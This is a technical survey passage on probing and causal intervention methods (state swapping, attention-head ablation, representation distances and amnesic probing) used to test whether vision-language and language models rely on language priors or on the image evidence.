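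Success on held-out question types would be stronger evidence than low entropy. Suppose "yes" makes up 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the training answers for four held-out types, and the probe predicts 75%, 65%, 40% and 20%. Its FVU is about 11%. A probe on features that contain no information would make the same prediction for every type and have an FVU of about 100% or more. One that always predicted "yes" would have an entropy of zero and an FVU of 350%. Features that only list the question type would also fail, because the entry for a held-out type is always zero during the probe's training, so the probe can't learn what it means.

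Failure would be harder to interpret, because the bias features might encode only the question type, with a later layer supplying the answer frequencies, or they might encode the bias toward "yes" differently for each type. There may also be too few yes/no question types for a precise result, though grouping questions by longer openings, such as "is there a clock", would provide more targets.

Similar wording could still help the probe, so the test needs a baseline that uses features from a language model never trained on VQA. Unlike a control task with random labels, this baseline would measure how well the wording alone predicts the real answer frequencies. A more decisive control would train two copies of the model on equal-sized samples, one from the VQA-CP training set and one from its test set. Researchers would then build bias features from both copies in the same way and probe them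 on the same questions, which neither copy had seen in training. If each copy's features predicted the answer frequencies in its own training data better than those in the other copy's, the wording of the questions could not explain the difference.

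## Interventions: whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe might predict the training answer frequencies even for question types it never trained on, yet the model might not use that information. Suppose a layer's features contain two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the model scores the answer "yes" as 3h₁. If h₂ is how often "yes" is right for the question type, a probe can recover that frequency perfectly, but changing h₂ never changes the answer. More generally, a change v to the features has no effect on the next step if Wv = 0, where W is that step's weight matrix.

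Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by altering the feature while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a probe that detects truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They broke the model's features into components and ranked them by their weight in the probe and by their effect on the model. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off components that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for components that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3 14B. A concept's category was often decodable, but changing the features along the relevant directions only weakly affected the model's words.

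### Swapping states between two images

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of images that differ in a count. In one pair, the first image shows an ostrich with two legs and an edited version shows it with three. Both images come with the question "How many legs does this animal have?", and the language prior favors "2" each time.

The main model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, numbered from 0. At each layer, Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe on the features at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The probe assigns each count from 1 to 9 a probability. They trained the probes only on questions that the model answered correctly, taken from a separate counting dataset. The probes therefore had little chance to learn from their labels that ostriches have two legs.

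On the edited images, the probe could decode both the true count and the familiar one at several layers, and later layers increasingly favored the familiar count. In 49.8% of the answers that followed the prior, the true count had passed 50% probability at an earlier layer. The share was 62.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. These figures include only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out examples. They may still be somewhat high, because the true count could pass the threshold at any of several layers. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often a third count, neither true nor familiar, passed 50%.

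They then compared the two images in each of 197 pairs. The 3B model answered correctly for 138 of the original images but only 6 of the edited ones. For each pair p, they took the probe's raw score for the true count of the edited image, minus its score for the familiar count. The change in this margin from the original image to the edited one is u_p, and the same change in the model's own output is M_p. At each layer they fitted the regression

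M_p = a_g(p) + β û_p + ε_p,

where û_p is u_p rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, a_g(p) is a separate constant for each topic, such as animals or flags, and ε_p is the error. The slope β shows how much the model's margin rises when the probe's margin rises by one standard deviation. It was 0.123 in layers 12 to 23 and 0.876 in layers 24 to 35. With a reworded question, the late slope was 0.909.

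A strong link in the last layers is expected, because the model computes its answer from the final layer's features, so a good probe there will follow the answer. The weak link in the middle layers is more informative, but noise in a probe's scores also flattens the slope, and the probes were less accurate in the earlier layers.

Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the 3B model on the original image, replaced the features at the last position of one layer with those from the edited image, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

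| Where the replacement took place | Average shift toward the true count | Share of the final-layer shift |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 | 22% |
| In layer 27, after attention | 0.227 | 75% |
| After layer 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| After the final layer | 0.301 | 100% |

Replacing the features after the final layer must reproduce the model's whole response to the edited image, because only the output calculation remains. Comparing replacements at different layers shows where the response arises. Replacements in layers 4 to 10 had a negligible effect, while the attention step in layer 27 alone added 0.160, just over half the total.

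Attention lets the features at one position draw on those at other positions, including the image. If the features are replaced before this step, the last position still draws on the original image in layer 27, whereas features replaced after it already include what attention drew from the edited image. The jump suggests that much of the evidence that affects the answer reaches the last position only at layer 27, and that the count a probe can find there in earlier layers has much less influence.

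Even the full response, a shift of 0.301, multiplies the odds of the true count over the familiar one by only about 1.35, which is not enough to reverse a strong preference for the familiar count.

Zhou and colleagues replaced states only in the 3B model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, they measured the link between probes and outputs, which also became consistently strong only in the later layers. They repeated some replacements using unrelated images with the same counts, which could show whether the count itself changes the answer. But this check covered only 12 pairs, and they don't report its results.

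They also blurred the images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps. Depending on the model, an average of 29% to 48% of answers stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects are present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the unchanged answers were 93.3% accurate. These results are weak evidence that the model ignores images, because an unchanged answer is the one the model gave to the clear image, and blurring cannot affect whether that answer is right. A model that used clear images well but answered "no" whenever the image was blurred would keep about half its answers on a balanced test, and most of them would be correct.

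### Following the evidence from pixels to the answer

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, intervened at more points, in eleven open models with eight architectures. Most of their tests used images that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted an image as a conflict only if the model favored the expected answer without the image. With the image, the models favored the answer shown in it in 64% to 82% of conflicts. The main measure was again a margin, here the raw score of the answer shown in the image minus that of the expected answer.

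They first edited the pixels. In ten of the eleven models, graying the unexpected object lowered the margin more than graying the rest of the image. Graying an area of the same size elsewhere moved the margin by at most 0.13. Sharpening the object or raising its contrast did not make the models follow the image more often.

To trace the evidence inside the models, Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on the clear image and replaced some of its features with those from a grayscale copy. They did this one block of layers at a time, either at the image's positions or at the answer position. Only replacements at the image's positions had an effect in the first layers, but replacements at the answer position had the largest effect by the last layers. They point out that this shift follows from how the models work, and that the informative result is the depth at which the effect at the answer position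 becomes the larger one. That depth ranged from 53% to 74% of the way through the layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was 73%, close to the relative depth of the jump that Zhou and colleagues found in the 3B version. A probe at the answer position can therefore miss evidence that is still stored at the image's positions.

Each layer has many attention heads, which operate in parallel. For each model, Vankadaru and DuTell used half of the conflicts to find the 20 heads that contribute most to the image's answer, then tested them on the other half. In seven of the eight architectures, replacing these heads' outputs with their averages reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. The effect in each of the seven was larger than for random heads from the same layers. In Gemma-3, the replacement reversed only 1.8%.

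These heads carry some of the image's evidence, but at least three quarters of the answers stayed the same without the heads' normal output. Tripling the heads' deviation from average corrected only 12% to 33% of the conflicts in which the answer had followed the prior, across the nine models tested. On a second dataset, strengthening the chosen heads worked better than strengthening random ones in only five of the nine models.

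The evidence followed much the same path through the model whether the image agreed or conflicted with the prior. This makes it less likely that these models override images through a separate mechanism that a debiasing method could simply switch off.

Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three LLaVA models on yes/no questions about ordinary photographs. Without an image, these models mostly gave a default "yes" or "no". This default is more like an answer prior than knowledge about parrots is. Steering the features along the direction linked to the default raised accuracy on questions where the default was wrong, lowered it where the default was right, and slightly reduced overall accuracy.

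The details vary considerably between architectures. Vankadaru and DuTell specified 19 tests in advance, of which two succeeded in every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results and three could not be completed.

### Comparing states with and without the image

*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance on the language prior without replacing any features. The study ran a model on each question with and without the image and compared its features at the last position, layer by layer. In the early layers, the distance between the two sets of features was similar for all questions. From some layer l* onward, the distance was larger for questions where removing the image changed the model's answer.

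Their measure, Total Visual Integration (TVI), is the average distance from that layer to the last layer, L:

TVI = [1/(L − l* + 1)] Σ_{l=l*}^{L} d(z_vis^l, z_blind^l),

where z_vis^l and z_blind^l are the features at layer l with and without the image, and d is usually the cosine distance. Long and colleagues read a low TVI as a sign of strong reliance on the prior. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, they set l* at 18.

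Long and colleagues found such a layer in all 60 combinations of ten models and six datasets. Some separation near the end is expected, though, because the answer comes from the final layer's features, so those features must change if the answer does. They chose l* by looking at graphs, but an automatic rule gave similar results.

To validate TVI, they compared it with whether the model's answers were correct. On VLind-Bench, whose images contradict common sense, the rank correlation for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 0.72 when they averaged distances from l* onward, and 0.15 for the layers before it. The amount of attention to the image correlated with correctness at only 0.09, and the change in the model's output at 0.30. TVI's advantage over the change in output was much smaller for InternVL3-8B on ViLP, another benchmark of this kind, where the correlations were 0.571 and 0.562.

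The VLind-Bench correlation may have a simpler explanation. Long and colleagues had the questions written so that the correct answer was always "yes", while common sense suggests "no". A model that answers "no" without the image can be right only when the image changes its answer, so the correlation may mostly show that features change more when the answer does.

Two other checks avoid this problem. In the first, pairing text-only questions with random photographs gave a lower TVI than standard visual benchmarks did, so TVI reflects more than the presence of an image. In the second, a method that increases attention to the image raised TVI from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.00% to 52.33%. These percentages are consistent with ViLP's 300 questions, on which the gain would be seven more correct answers. The features can evidently change a lot without improving accuracy much.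 TVI counts all changes in the features equally, including those that don't affect later layers.

### Removing a feature

Another kind of intervention deletes information and checks whether the model still works. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for a property and remove the direction that the probe relies on. For a single direction w, the new features are

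h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²) w.

They then train another probe on what is left and repeat the process until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The model then continues its computation from the altered features. If its accuracy falls more than it does when they remove the same number of random directions, they conclude that the model used the property.

They applied this to BERT's predictions of words in a text. Before any removal, accuracy was about 94%.

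| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start, compared with the 59% accuracy expected from guessing, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was about 0.09, although six properties are too few for a precise estimate. The result also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

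Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's features, so it destroyed much other information too. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a more precise removal method, warns that such large interventions make it hard to attribute the damage to the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. They also tried removing only one direction per class, the difference between the class's average features and the average of the rest. Removing part of speech this way lowered accuracy to 86.9%, compared with 73.0% in their rerun of the original method, so much of the original drop came from removing other information.

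Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on the wrong features even when the right ones are enough for perfect accuracy.

Suppose a language inference model has one feature for negation words and one for contradiction. Sentence pairs with a negation word have the values (1, 1) or (3, −1), and pairs without one have (−1, −1) or (−3, 1). The first feature alone separates the two groups perfectly. But a common training objective places the probe's boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, so the probe adds the two features together, which keeps those examples √2 away instead of 1. Removing the direction this probe uses turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which erases the contradiction feature too. A model that judged contradiction only from the second feature would then have to guess on the pairs at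 (1, 1), although it never used negation.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on models they had trained not to use the property. In one experiment, the task was to detect contradictions in MNLI, and the property was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, repeatedly removing the probe's directions reduced the model's accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on negation. Removing random directions is a poor control here, because they are less likely than the probe's directions to overlap with the task's features.

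Using class averages doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example, if (1, 1) and (3, −1) are equally common, the average is (2, 0), so the method removes only the negation feature. If three quarters of the pairs are (1, 1), the average is (1.5, 0.5), so the method also removes part of the contradiction feature. Balancing the examples before choosing what to remove therefore helps, which fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that accuracy did not fall to chance when the two features were uncorrelated.

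### Testing a bias representation

The effect of removing features that carry an answer prior is hard to interpret, because the prior depends on the question type, which the model also legitimately needs. A model that can no longer distinguish "how many" from "what color" will lose accuracy whether or not it relied on the prior. The reversed-weights test that Patil and colleagues ran on their ATE-D model has a similar problem.

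Swapping features allows a more specific prediction about which answer should gain. In TE-D, the confounder feature z_c has the same form as the biased model's feature z_θ, so researchers could replace it with the confounder feature z_c* from another question:

z′ = z_θ − z_c + z_c*.

They would then pass z′ to the biased model's answer layer. Suppose "yes" makes up 30% of the training answers for the first question's type and 90% for the second's. If z_c carries the prior and the model relies on it fully, the log-odds of "yes" should rise by about

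ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ 3.0.

The correct answers to the donor questions should be "yes" and "no" equally often, so that evidence from their images favors neither. Swaps between types with the same share of "yes" answers should have little effect on average, and so should random changes of the same size. If the answers follow the donors' priors, the model uses what z_c contains. If a probe finds the prior in z_c but the swap changes nothing, subtracting z_c is unlikely to make the answers less dependent on that prior.

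The altered feature z′ may be unlike anything the model produces naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the problem with features that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found that three common intervention methods shift features away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the shift doesn't affect the rest of the model's computation, but it can also activate parts of the network that normal inputs leave inactive. The model might then give the predicted answer through a mechanism it never uses on normal inputs.

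Zhou and colleagues swapped states from real runs, which reduces this risk, but the other positions still held features of a different image. Tripling the effect of attention heads is riskier. Researchers could check whether z′ is about as close to real features as real features are to one another, and whether partial swaps have proportionally smaller effects.

A model may still use the prior even if a swap changes nothing, because the same information may be available elsewhere. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover most of it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. Similarly, a model could reconstruct an answer prior from the words of the question after an intervention removed it from one layer. Swapping the features at several layers at once would make this harder, but it would also move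 the model further from its natural states.
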